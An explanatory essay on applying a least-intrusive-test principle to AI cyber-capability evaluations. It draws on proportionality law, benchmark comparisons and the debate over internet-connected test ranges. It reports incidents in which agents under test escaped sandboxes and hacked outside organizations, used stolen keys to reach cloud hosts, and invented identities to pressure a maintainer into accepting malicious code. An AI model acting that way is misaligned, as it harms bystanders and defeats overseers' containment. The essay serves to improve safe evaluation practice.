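# The Least-Intrusive-Test Principle in Authorized Security Evaluation of AI Systems

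## What the least-intrusive-test principle asks of a security evaluator

A security evaluation of an AI system tests either what the system can do in a cyberattack or how well it withstands one. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, as do government institutes and specialist firms. The tests themselves can crash a machine, expose private data, or let an AI system act against people who have nothing to do with the test. Under the least-intrusive-test principle, evaluators run a risky test only if the result would tell them something they need to know, a less intrusive test would not tell them as much, and the knowledge is worth the risk. A test's intrusiveness is how far it interferes with systems, data or people, including people not involved in it.

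The problem is older than AI. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency NIST on securing the computers that run factories and pipelines, describes an accident that began with a ping sweep. A ping sweep sends a brief message to every address on a network to see which machines answer. Someone ran one on a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, and an arm whose controller had been on standby became active and swung about 180 degrees. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) had already described the same accident and said that a person was in the room, luckily out of the arm's reach.

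A ping sweep is about the mildest thing a security tester does, and on an office network nobody would notice it. But Duggan explained that many industrial controllers have old, slow processors, and that their network software can contain bugs that ordinary use never exposes. How intrusive a test is therefore depends on what it touches as well as on what the tester does. In a second accident, a ping sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

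Duggan, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, advised testers to ask first why the test was necessary, and then to look for another way to get the same facts.

| What the tester wants to know | Usual test on an office network | Gentler substitute on a control network |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the tables in switches and routers, trace the cables by hand, or listen to traffic without sending any |
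| Which services each machine runs | Port scan | List the open ports from the machine itself, or scan a duplicate |
| Which known flaws those services have | Vulnerability scan | Read the software's version on the machine and look it up in a public catalogue of flaws, or scan a duplicate |

None of these substitutes sends test traffic to a working system. Duggan reckoned that they would yield most, if not all, of the same information for a little more effort. This case suits the principle well because most of the facts were already stored in a router or on a hard disk. But no file records what an AI model can do in an attack, so evaluators generally have to let the model attempt one to find out.

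### Four questions

In practice the principle comes down to four questions, which evaluators should be able to answer before a test starts.

1. What decision will the result inform? A company may be deciding whether to release a model, or which filters to put on it. If it would decide the same way whatever the test showed, even an informative result is a poor reason to put anyone at risk.

2. Would a gentler test do? The comparison is with tests of similar informational value, meaning tests that tell evaluators about as much about the risk they are assessing. The chip factory's ping sweep fails here. Its purpose was an inventory of the machines on the network, and tracing the cables would have produced one.

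3. Who has authorized this one? Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, and its scope is the set of systems, methods and times it covers. The gas utility's consultants had permission to test the office network and caused the damage outside it. Testers and clients normally put the scope into rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defined as the detailed guidelines and constraints that govern a security test, settled before it begins. They also name the people to contact and the conditions for stopping.

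4. Can it be stopped and undone? Stopping takes a stop rule: a condition, fixed in advance, on which the test must halt, and a named person or program able to halt it. Duggan wanted plant operators to know that a test was under way and, where manual control was possible, someone present who could take it. Reversibility is a separate matter. The gas flowed again after four hours, but nobody could restore the wafers.

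A test can do well on three of these questions and fail the fourth. Even good answers to all four do not settle whether the knowledge is worth the risk, since two careful evaluators could agree on every answer and still weigh them differently.

### Tests of defences and tests of capability

The older kind of security evaluation tests defences. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a client's systems and report the weaknesses they find. A red team goes further and imitates a particular adversary, often without warning the staff who would have to respond. Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues list three benefits of such tests: they find vulnerabilities to patch, they show how well measures such as firewalls work, and the more advanced ones train the people who handle incidents. The client owns the target, wants the result, and bears most of the damage if something breaks.

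A capability test examines the attacker, and the target is there only to give it something to attack. The attacker is usually an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common format, the capture-the-flag task. Evaluators invent a scenario and tell the model that another machine on the network holds a secret, known as the flag. The model must break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. Anthropic began testing its models this way in February 2025, with a set of 40 tasks.

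Larger exercises take place on a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) routinely uses ranges, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real ones. The agent normally works inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses while restricting what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world.

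Isolation comes in degrees, though. OpenAI let some of its sandboxes fetch software through an internal server. AISI isolated its agents from the rest of its infrastructure but deliberately gave them open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. A reader who knows only that a test ran "in a sandbox" therefore can't tell whether outsiders were safe from it.

Capability tests also tend to run with reduced safeguards. AI companies ship their models with filters, often called classifiers, that block dangerous uses. Evaluators frequently switch these off because, when a filtered model fails a hacking task, they cannot easily tell whether it lacked the skill or the filter blocked it. The company also needs to know the model's full ability in order to choose safeguards for its release, which OpenAI gave as a reason for its own tests. OpenAI (2026), in an August post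 about outside testers, cautioned that results from such settings do not show how the public versions ordinarily behave.

Evaluators do not always remove the same safeguards. In the evaluations that Anthropic described, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. Either approach removes a safeguard that protected others from the agent, and the sandbox has to make up for it. Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only with appropriate containment. This is awkward because evaluators run the least restrained form of a model when they know least about what it can do.

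### A rule from the law of surveillance

The principle is related to the legal requirement of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain these three criteria as they appear in EU law and apply them to the tests that a regulator may demand of AI companies. A measure is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim, necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

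Suppose a household wants to know whether its smoke alarm works. Ringing the doorbell is not a suitable test, since it reveals nothing about the alarm. Lighting a fire in a wastebasket is suitable but not necessary, because a can of test smoke would reveal as much. Pressing the alarm's button is gentler than either, but on many alarms it mainly checks the battery and the horn, so it cannot replace the smoke for testing the sensor. If the household instead wants to know how everyone would behave in a burning house at night, and only a real fire would show it, then the fire passes the first two steps but fails the third.

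English courts ask much the same of the state when it intrudes on people's private lives. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, written for CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) trace the test's current form to a 2013 Supreme Court case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. A judge asks whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, whether a less intrusive measure is available, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

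In interviews with officials and lawyers, Janjeva and colleagues noticed that "necessity" sometimes meant the first of these questions and sometimes the third. Security evaluators can easily confuse the two as well. They may need to know whether a model can attack a power company without needing to test it on a network with a live internet connection.

There is also an argument for putting most of the weight on the third question. Janjeva and colleagues recount the view that searching for the least intrusive means protects rights better than a general weighing of benefit against harm, because comparing measures makes people more aware of the alternatives. Weighing leaves more room for personal preference, and they cite a study in which legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to sway their judgement of whether an action was proportionate. Evaluators who badly want a result are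 presumably no less susceptible to this, so they have reason to look for less intrusive tests before arguing about whether the risk is worth it.

State hacking is the closest precedent, since it also involves breaking into a computer to learn something. The campaign group Privacy International proposes conditions for governments to meet before hacking. Under its *Hacking Safeguard 3 Necessity and Proportionality*, an authority must show a high probability that hacking will produce evidence of a serious crime or a threat to national security. It must have exhausted all less intrusive methods, or show that they would be futile. It must also specify the method, extent and duration of the hack, confine itself to relevant data, and assess the possible damage to the target "and systems generally" and how it would mitigate or correct that damage. These conditions cover all four of the evaluator's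 questions in some form.

Privacy International's standard for state hacking does not fit penetration testing exactly. The owner of a system under a penetration test has usually asked for the test, but the target of state hacking has not agreed to it, so official authorization has to stand in for consent. Privacy International is also stricter about alternatives than EU law, as Mougan and colleagues describe it. An investigator who must exhaust gentler methods has to try a promising one even if it would probably yield less. Under the EU standard of equal effectiveness, a gentler method that yields appreciably less does not count as a substitute, and the choice is made at the balancing step.

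### Three kinds of cost

The surveillance rule mainly protects the person under surveillance. A security evaluation can harm several parties, and a test that limits harm to one may increase it for another, so "least intrusive" is unclear until someone specifies for whom.

One burden of a test falls on the company whose AI system is being evaluated. Mougan and colleagues include any interference with the company's business, infrastructure or users, for instance when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its service. They also include the staff time and computing power that the test uses. Of a test's burdens, this one matters most to a regulator, who can compel a company to bear it.

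Damage to the tested system is a separate category of harm, which includes the frozen controller in the chip factory and private data that a penetration tester happens to see. The owner has normally accepted some of this risk, and can make backups and keep staff at hand. A capability test on a cyber range does almost no harm of this kind, because the evaluators built the target for the agent to break.

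Harm to outsiders is the hardest to justify, since people like the gas utility's customers have not agreed to anything. Surveillance lawyers use the term "collateral intrusion" for intrusion on people who are of no interest to the investigation. Janjeva and colleagues note that investigators tolerate more of it when lives are at stake.

People disagree about how to add up intrusions on many people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal heard a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and held that a negligible effect on one person does not matter more because others suffer it too. Critics reply that many negligible intrusions can add up to a disproportionate one. The same dispute would arise if an AI agent sent a single harmless probe to each of several thousand strangers' machines, and in that case the critics seem to have the stronger argument. The court was ruling on one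 man's complaint about his own rights, while evaluators deciding in advance have to consider everyone the test might reach. A probe that is harmless to nearly every machine may also reach one it could disrupt, such as the controller of that robotic arm.

Evaluators can rank the same tests in opposite orders depending on which burdens they put first. Opening a cyber range to the internet is a cheaper and easier way to give an agent the tools it needs than copying them into a closed range, but it exposes outsiders to risk. Evaluators who count only money and inconvenience will therefore consider the open range less burdensome, while those who put outsiders first will consider it more intrusive.

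In 2026 three organizations disclosed that agents under test had targeted outside parties. AISI caught an agent trying to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Anthropic (2026) counted four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems, three of them in tests with the security firm Irregular. At OpenAI, models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

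## The legal view: of two equally informative tests, require the less burdensome

The fullest legal account of the principle covers only the company whose model is under test. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the main chatbots, to evaluate them for risks to society at large. Mougan and colleagues wrote about proportionality with these tests in mind. Several of them work at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and their article grew out of workshops there. The Commission says in the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the article does not commit the AI Office.

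Under the necessity step, a regulator may require only the less burdensome of two equally informative tests. The hard part is deciding when two tests are equally informative and whose burdens to count.

### What makes a test suitable

A test has to be suitable before anyone compares its burden with another's. For Mougan and colleagues this depends on its informational value, which they judge by four criteria:

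- A realistic test reflects the conditions of an actual attack, with noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour.
- A sensitive test registers meaningful changes in what a model can do. A test that every model passes is not sensitive, and neither is one that every model fails.
- A specific test measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as a skill that a particular kind of attack requires.
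- A rigorous test follows the science of measurement, so that its results are valid and reliable.

A multiple-choice quiz on hacking is easy to repeat and score, which helps with rigour, but it is not very realistic, and it stops being sensitive once every leading model gets full marks. Mougan and colleagues treat all four criteria as matters of degree and want regulators to decide case by case, with scientific advice, how much of each is enough. They also want evaluators to consider how the company will release the model, because the same skill poses a different risk in a public product than in one with tight access controls.

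### The curve of burden against effectiveness

Judging whether a test is necessary means comparing it with other tests. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of burden against effectiveness, which they measure by informational value. Each curve represents a method, such as a particular benchmark. Each point on a curve represents one way of running that method, such as with a certain number of tasks or a certain set of tools for the model.

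The settings can greatly affect the result. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 on 300 tasks from *CyberGym*, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. It solved 7.7% of them with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Evaluators who used only the less expensive setting would have seen about a third of the ability that the model showed with high reasoning.

A test lies on the graph's frontier if no other test gives evaluators at least as much information with a smaller burden. Let e be a test's effectiveness and b its burden. Test t is suitable if e(t) reaches some minimum, and necessary if no test s has e(s) ≥ e(t) and b(s) < b(t). Suppose test A yields 5 units of information for $1,000, B yields 5 units for $4,000, and C yields 9 units for $4,000. A and C are on the frontier, but B is not, because A yields as much information for a quarter of the money.

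Evaluators then weigh burden against information to choose a test on the frontier. If a test's burden is clearly out of proportion to what it would reveal, a less burdensome but less informative one may be better. The choice depends on the latest estimate of the model's risk, how confident evaluators are in that estimate, the size of the company, and whether the company caused the difficulty itself. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to precaution, which favours further testing until evaluators are adequately confident about the risk.

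### Three benchmarks, all of them "necessary"

For example, Mougan and colleagues consider the risk that someone uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks in which the model attacks software inside a controlled environment.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) describes the simplest test. It used a copy of the web server Nginx in which the organizers of a security competition had planted 14 flaws. (Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article.) The researchers gave the model help that a real attacker would not get: they showed it the files that contained the flaw, told it what kind of error to trigger, and allowed it up to 15 attempts.

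Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, instead collected flaws for which organizations had paid outside researchers rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's project because the software never checked whether they were allowed to. Agents had to detect, exploit or patch a flaw, and the team could make detection easier by revealing more of the original bug report. Adding each system or task took up to tens of hours of labour.

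CyberGym is the largest of the three. The agent normally receives a short description of a known flaw and the program's whole codebase, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and must write an input that crashes the program. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the same input does not crash the repaired version.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
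| Flaws | 14, planted in one web server | 40, from 25 real systems | 1,507, from 188 real projects |
| Running cost | About £1 to $327 per model | $78 to $862 per agent, for all three kinds of task | About $3,000 for a full run |
| Best original result | 13 of 14 | 12.5% for detecting, 67.5% for exploiting, 90% for patching | 22% |
| Standard error for a model that solves half the flaws | 13 percentage points | 8 points | 1.3 points |

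The last row follows from the number of flaws alone. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). With 14 tasks, evaluators can barely tell a mediocre model from a good one.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark has versions on the frontier. HonestCyberEval provides a little information with very little burden, and neither of the others provides as much with less. But 14 planted flaws in one program cannot show how a model performs on many kinds of software, however often evaluators run the test. BountyBench can show more of that, and CyberGym adds precision. "Necessary" therefore means roughly "not wasteful" here, which is weaker than its everyday meaning, and a regulator that finds all three tests necessary may still require only one.

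The article ranks the three burdens in words, and the published costs complicate the ranking. Wang and colleagues also offer a random subset of 300 CyberGym tasks, which at the same rate would cost about $600, less than the most expensive BountyBench run. All these sums are trivial for a company that trains leading models, so the example explains the reasoning well but is an easy case. A test that delayed a release, or needed access to a model's internals, would be a harder one.

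A regulator choosing among the three might start with the least burdensome, HonestCyberEval. It gives the model so much help that a model that fails it would probably fail against real targets too, but success is only a weak sign of danger. The regulator would then require BountyBench or CyberGym if the model succeeded or if something else indicated higher risk. Mougan and colleagues recommend this pattern in general, starting with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions and moving on to realistic tasks, with tools and long running times, if the early results are inconclusive or worrying.

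Failures need a closer look than a score allows, though. Triggering one of the flaws in Nginx required a web address of more than 2,000 characters. Ristea and Mavroudis found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the weak spot and sent long addresses, but none was long enough, so it got no credit. Another model, o1-preview, at first refused some tasks that it later solved. A regulator that stopped testing after such failures would have mistaken a near miss or a refusal for inability.

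The more common problem with the latest models is that they succeed too often for a test to be informative. The research group Epoch AI judged CyberGym "essentially saturated" in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published four months after the *Science* article. The most demanding of the three benchmarks therefore no longer meets the criterion of sensitivity for leading models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor with 920 flaws, which covers finding, proving and repairing a flaw. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls for tests in environments that resemble real production systems in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). As models improve, the least burdensome suitable test becomes more burdensome, and a test that would have been excessive for a model in 2025 may be the minimum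 for its successor.

### Documents before access in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a similar order, from lighter checks to heavier ones, but does not always require the lighter ones first. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check that a company is complying with the Act, but only where the information it has already requested under Article 91 "is insufficient". The Act sets no such condition for evaluations that investigate systemic risk. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for access, but it does not have to, so the article itself allows it to go straight to testing where the concern is systemic risk.

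The European Commission's *Article 74* is firmer. It gives national authorities access to the documentation and development data sets of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems for law enforcement and border control. Paragraph 13 allows them to see the source code only if it is necessary for judging whether the system meets the Act's requirements and checks based on the company's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

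Article 92 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Article 74 has applied since the same day, but its rule on source code has little use for now because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the requirements against which the code would be checked. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

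The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details of Article 92 evaluations. The Commission must specify the access it wants, and that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model) and anything the company's own employees can access. The Commission may also have the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The regulation cites proportionality but contains no fixed hierarchy of access levels.

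In April, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) had asked for this kind of stepwise approach, calling the access powers in the draft disproportionate. It wanted evaluators to use an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, when documents were not enough. Model access would be "only a measure of last resort". Whether that is reasonable depends on how much evaluators can learn through an API.

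### What each level of access reveals

In their January 2026 preprint *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can learn | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
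| AL1 | Queries to the model, including versions without safety training or filters; its written reasoning; basic information about its training and safeguards | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities | Staff time, and at least 20 working days of access |
| AL2 | The ability to train the model further; the probabilities behind its outputs; the responses of its filters; details of the company's own tests | Hidden abilities, and more accurate estimates of known ones | Evaluators could infer parts of the model's design, and leaked ways round the filters could help attackers |
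| AL3 | The model's internal activity as it runs; a detailed breakdown of its training data; full internal test reports | Dangerous behaviour that queries can miss entirely | The greatest risk that someone reconstructs or steals the model, and more than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in ability. AL3 might suit models whose release depends on the result. As far as they know, outside evaluators have not yet had AL3 access to a closed commercial model. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 today, because the companies can keep the model on their own servers and bind evaluators to secrecy. In practice, outside evaluators have often had less time than even AL1 provides; those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

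A company can provide some of the AL2 tools through an API, so API access is not always shallow. But ordinary queries are a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues think that even the full training data would not make up for a lack of internal access when looking for one. CCIA Europe's preference is therefore sensible as a guide to what to try first, as long as nobody treats the results of ordinary queries as equivalent to those of a deeper examination.

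Deeper access can also reduce other burdens. Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs need fewer samples to reach a statistically significant result, which partly compensates for a short evaluation. A graph with a single axis for burden represents this poorly, because a test may intrude further into the model but take less of the company's time. Someone has to decide how much secrecy to give up to avoid a week of delay.

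### When are two tests equally effective?

Comparing how informative tests are is even harder than comparing how burdensome they are. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that regulators still lack a method for determining which tests are equally effective, and they list this as an open research problem. One test may be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less informative about another, and every result is uncertain. Mougan and colleagues propose using a set of measures instead of a single score, then judging whether the remaining differences matter for the risk at hand. If the differences are negligible, the tests count as equal and only the least burdensome is necessary.

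The result then depends largely on which differences in information count as negligible. CyberGym covers memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, so it has nothing like the Lunary flaw, where the program worked normally but never checked the user's permission. On a strict reading, the two benchmarks are not equally informative, so neither can be excluded in favor of the other. If tests are compared on enough aspects, almost every one is the best at something, so nearly all count as necessary and the decision depends entirely on balancing. A loose reading could instead let a company dismiss a revealing test as redundant by arguing that a less burdensome one already covers the same risk. Quantifying the information would expose these disagreements but not settle them.

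The necessity step seems most useful for comparing two versions of one test. Evaluators can run the same tasks on a cyber range with live internet access and on a closed one with the tools already copied in. If the scores match, that is good evidence that the two versions are equally informative for the test's purpose. But the versions differ mainly in the danger to people outside the test, whom the framework leaves out.

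### Adding bystanders to the list of burdens

Mougan and colleagues count only the burdens on the provider and its users, not those on bystanders. This is understandable for a rule about what regulators may demand of companies. The AI Act protects participants in some real-world trials, partly by requiring that an AI system's decisions be reversible, but these protections do not cover a stranger whose server an agent attacks, because the stranger has not joined a trial.

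Leaving out the risk to strangers can produce a perverse result. Suppose the open range costs $3,000 to run, the closed one costs $5,000, and they are equally informative. If a regulator counts only the provider's burdens, the closed range is off the frontier, and requiring it would be asking for more than necessary. If the regulator also counts the risk to strangers, and judges that avoiding it is worth more than the extra $2,000, the closed range becomes the necessary test instead.

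Balancing also changes when the burden falls on a third party. It is reasonable to adjust for a company's size when the company bears the burden itself, because a large company can absorb a burden that would cripple a small one. The same adjustment makes no sense for a third party, who loses just as much when a server goes down whether a start-up or a large company ran the test.

The order of the access levels from least to most burdensome can also reverse. AL1 is the mildest for the developer, but it already includes versions of the model without safety training or filters, and an evaluator could set one of these to attack a network. Studying the model's internal activity on the company's own servers requires AL3 but need not involve an attack on anything.

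Even a well-contained test can affect bystanders. While agents were reproducing old flaws in CyberGym, some of their inputs also crashed the latest versions of the programs. Wang and colleagues traced these crashes to nine previously unknown flaws, and a separate search of 431 projects brought the total to 34. The agents had not touched any outsider's machine, but the evaluators now had ways to crash software that people were using. They reported the flaws to the projects' maintainers and withheld the crashing inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. This probably left bystanders better off, though a leak before the patches would have left them worse off. A full account of the burden on bystanders would therefore include what evaluators do with their results, and would sometimes show a benefit.

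Moving from less demanding tests to more demanding ones also looks riskier when the risk to bystanders is counted. A regulator moves to a more realistic test because the model has passed an easier one, and a model that passes is also more likely to be able to break out of the next sandbox. Slater told Axios that models try to escape onto the cloud machine they are running on, using any keys they can reach. Starting with the least demanding test protects bystanders only if containment gets stronger as the tests become more realistic.

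## Two views among evaluators: test under realistic conditions, or seal the test by default

Evaluators disagree sharply about whether a capability test should have an internet connection. Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malware or unfinished apps inside cannot damage anyone else's systems. After models under test broke into real organizations' systems in 2026, some specialists proposed giving certain models controlled internet access instead of isolating them more tightly, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). They argued that a model cut off from the internet may look weaker than it is. Others want tests isolated by default, with every connection treated as an exception. Anthropic has set out this position in the most detail.

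### The case for realism

Dan Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, the security firm whose test environment let several companies' models onto the internet by mistake. He argues that evaluators have "an obligation, as a group" to find out what models can do, and that this means getting them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

The argument for realistic testing depends on how developers use the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to make the public version of a model refuse hacking tasks. If a test misses the model's skill at hacking, the developer has less reason to take that precaution, and the model reaches the public with weaker safeguards than it needs. The people harmed as a result are outsiders, like the owner of a server hacked during a test. They are harder to count because the harm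 comes later and through somebody else's attack, but an evaluator who cares about bystanders has to consider them too.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August 2026, applies this reasoning to internet access. It calls controlled access "at times critical for realistic evaluations", since real attackers rely on the internet and threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular has been moving from single tasks to long scenarios like this one. Its *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that a real operation chains many tasks together, so a model's scores on separate tasks may be weak evidence of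 whether it could carry out the whole operation.

AISI also cited realism as its reason for opening its cyber ranges to the internet with the filters off, which it describes as common practice in the field. In one such test, some agents targeted real people. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, still called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He added, however, that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start.

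In AISI's test, an agent also invented identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had not set out to measure this behavior, and the agent would have had nobody to deceive in a sealed range with no people in it.

Anthropic has since studied similar behaviour without involving outsiders. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 flawed environments that it could cheat, then placing it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. A second language model made up the result of every command, so no real systems were at risk. The badly trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same scenarios, although Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real project from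 AISI's range. This difference proves little, because the models and conditions were not necessarily the same. But people on Lahav's side worry about this kind of gap between simulated and real behaviour, and a simulation can only test for behaviour that someone has already thought of.

### Where realism adds little

Lahav's side has good reason to say that attackers have internet access. Its claim that they face no filters is true of only some models. Anyone can download a model with public weights and customize it, but a customer of a closed model has to get around its filters first, so testing that model without them overstates what most attackers could do with the public version.

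A live connection can also make a result harder to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test, which is a reason to make those settings resemble the real threat. But Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, pointed out that broadening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, or to several agents, introduces more sources of variance. The open internet is about as broad as a setting can be, so connecting a test to it can add many such sources.

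This went wrong in AISI's test when an agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents, possibly running on different models, found and used them. The usual formula for the standard error of a score assumes that runs are independent, and these were not.

A real target also doesn't guarantee an informative test. In Irregular's scenario, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real domain, and a handful of runs attacked the real site. Irregular concluded that it had learned nothing notable about any model's abilities, because the site lacked common security measures and most leading models could easily have exploited it. The incident is also poor evidence about the policy Lahav defends, because Irregular had left the connection open by accident and nobody was controlling it.

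Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber gave Insurance Journal a weaker argument for connected tests. He said models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and "the damage is done". But existing damage does not make further damage acceptable. In the same article, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about, which seems a better reason to slow down than to carry on.

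### The case for sealing the test by default

On 31 August Anthropic published the practices it now asks of every organization testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It had suspended outside cyber evaluations of those models after the summer's incidents, and it resumed them with these practices in place. Anthropic says it also follows the practices internally.

By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, which runs on separate servers, and evaluators keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. They must verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model seems to need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator assess together whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went outside its scope.

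Anthropic gives two reasons why cyber evaluations need more protection than ordinary use of a model. The evaluations create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity" in working around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. The number of runs matters because incidents are rare. Irregular says they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one in n runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 63% for 10,000 runs. An evaluator who saw nothing unusual in the first hundred runs would have learned very little about whether the whole series was safe.

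The rate can be far higher on an open range. In AISI's test, agents acted outside the scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The task was unusually hard and some prompts contained errors, so the connection does not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that evaluators should not assume a low rate in one setup will hold in another.

Checking the isolation once is not enough, partly because the world outside the sandbox changes. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name does not belong to anyone, but it missed a little-known domain, and people register new domains all the time. It now recommends repeating the check before each run. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, points out that the environment can be wrong even when the contract defines the scope correctly. It proposes recording the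 configuration of every evaluation, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell which clients' tests it affected.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to attack the sandbox before they rely on it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of attempts.

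That takes time, and outside evaluators don't have much. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model. In November Lahav cited time pressure when discussing the configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). An AI company can't have both lengthy checks and results in three days, and it can change the deadline more easily than the checks.

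Outside critics have been harsher about open ranges than Anthropic has. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing. Given that the filters were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, emphasizes monitoring instead. Speaking to Scientific American, he distinguished OpenAI's agents, which found a way out of their containment, from the Anthropic and Meta tests, which someone connected by accident, and AISI's test, which was connected on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring any of them: "You just don't test without monitoring." The claim that nobody was monitoring is slightly too strong, because AISI's general security monitoring did catch the problem, though only after the agents had been active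 for about three days. Martin's rule applies to sealed tests as much as open ones, since a sealed test may have a way out that its operators don't know about.

### Why an impossible task is dangerous

Anthropic also requires its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, more for safety than for good measurement. When a target is offline or a task cannot be completed, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to act outside the test's scope.

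If the target is switched off, a human tester will probably phone the client, but an agent told to retrieve a flag may keep searching. If a connection is open, it can search other people's machines. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks such near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods.

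Anthropic reports a related effect in training, where environments that allow cheating, or can't be completed without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In spring 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included broken tasks. It suspects that the flaws it missed helped cause the later incidents, but it hasn't shown this.

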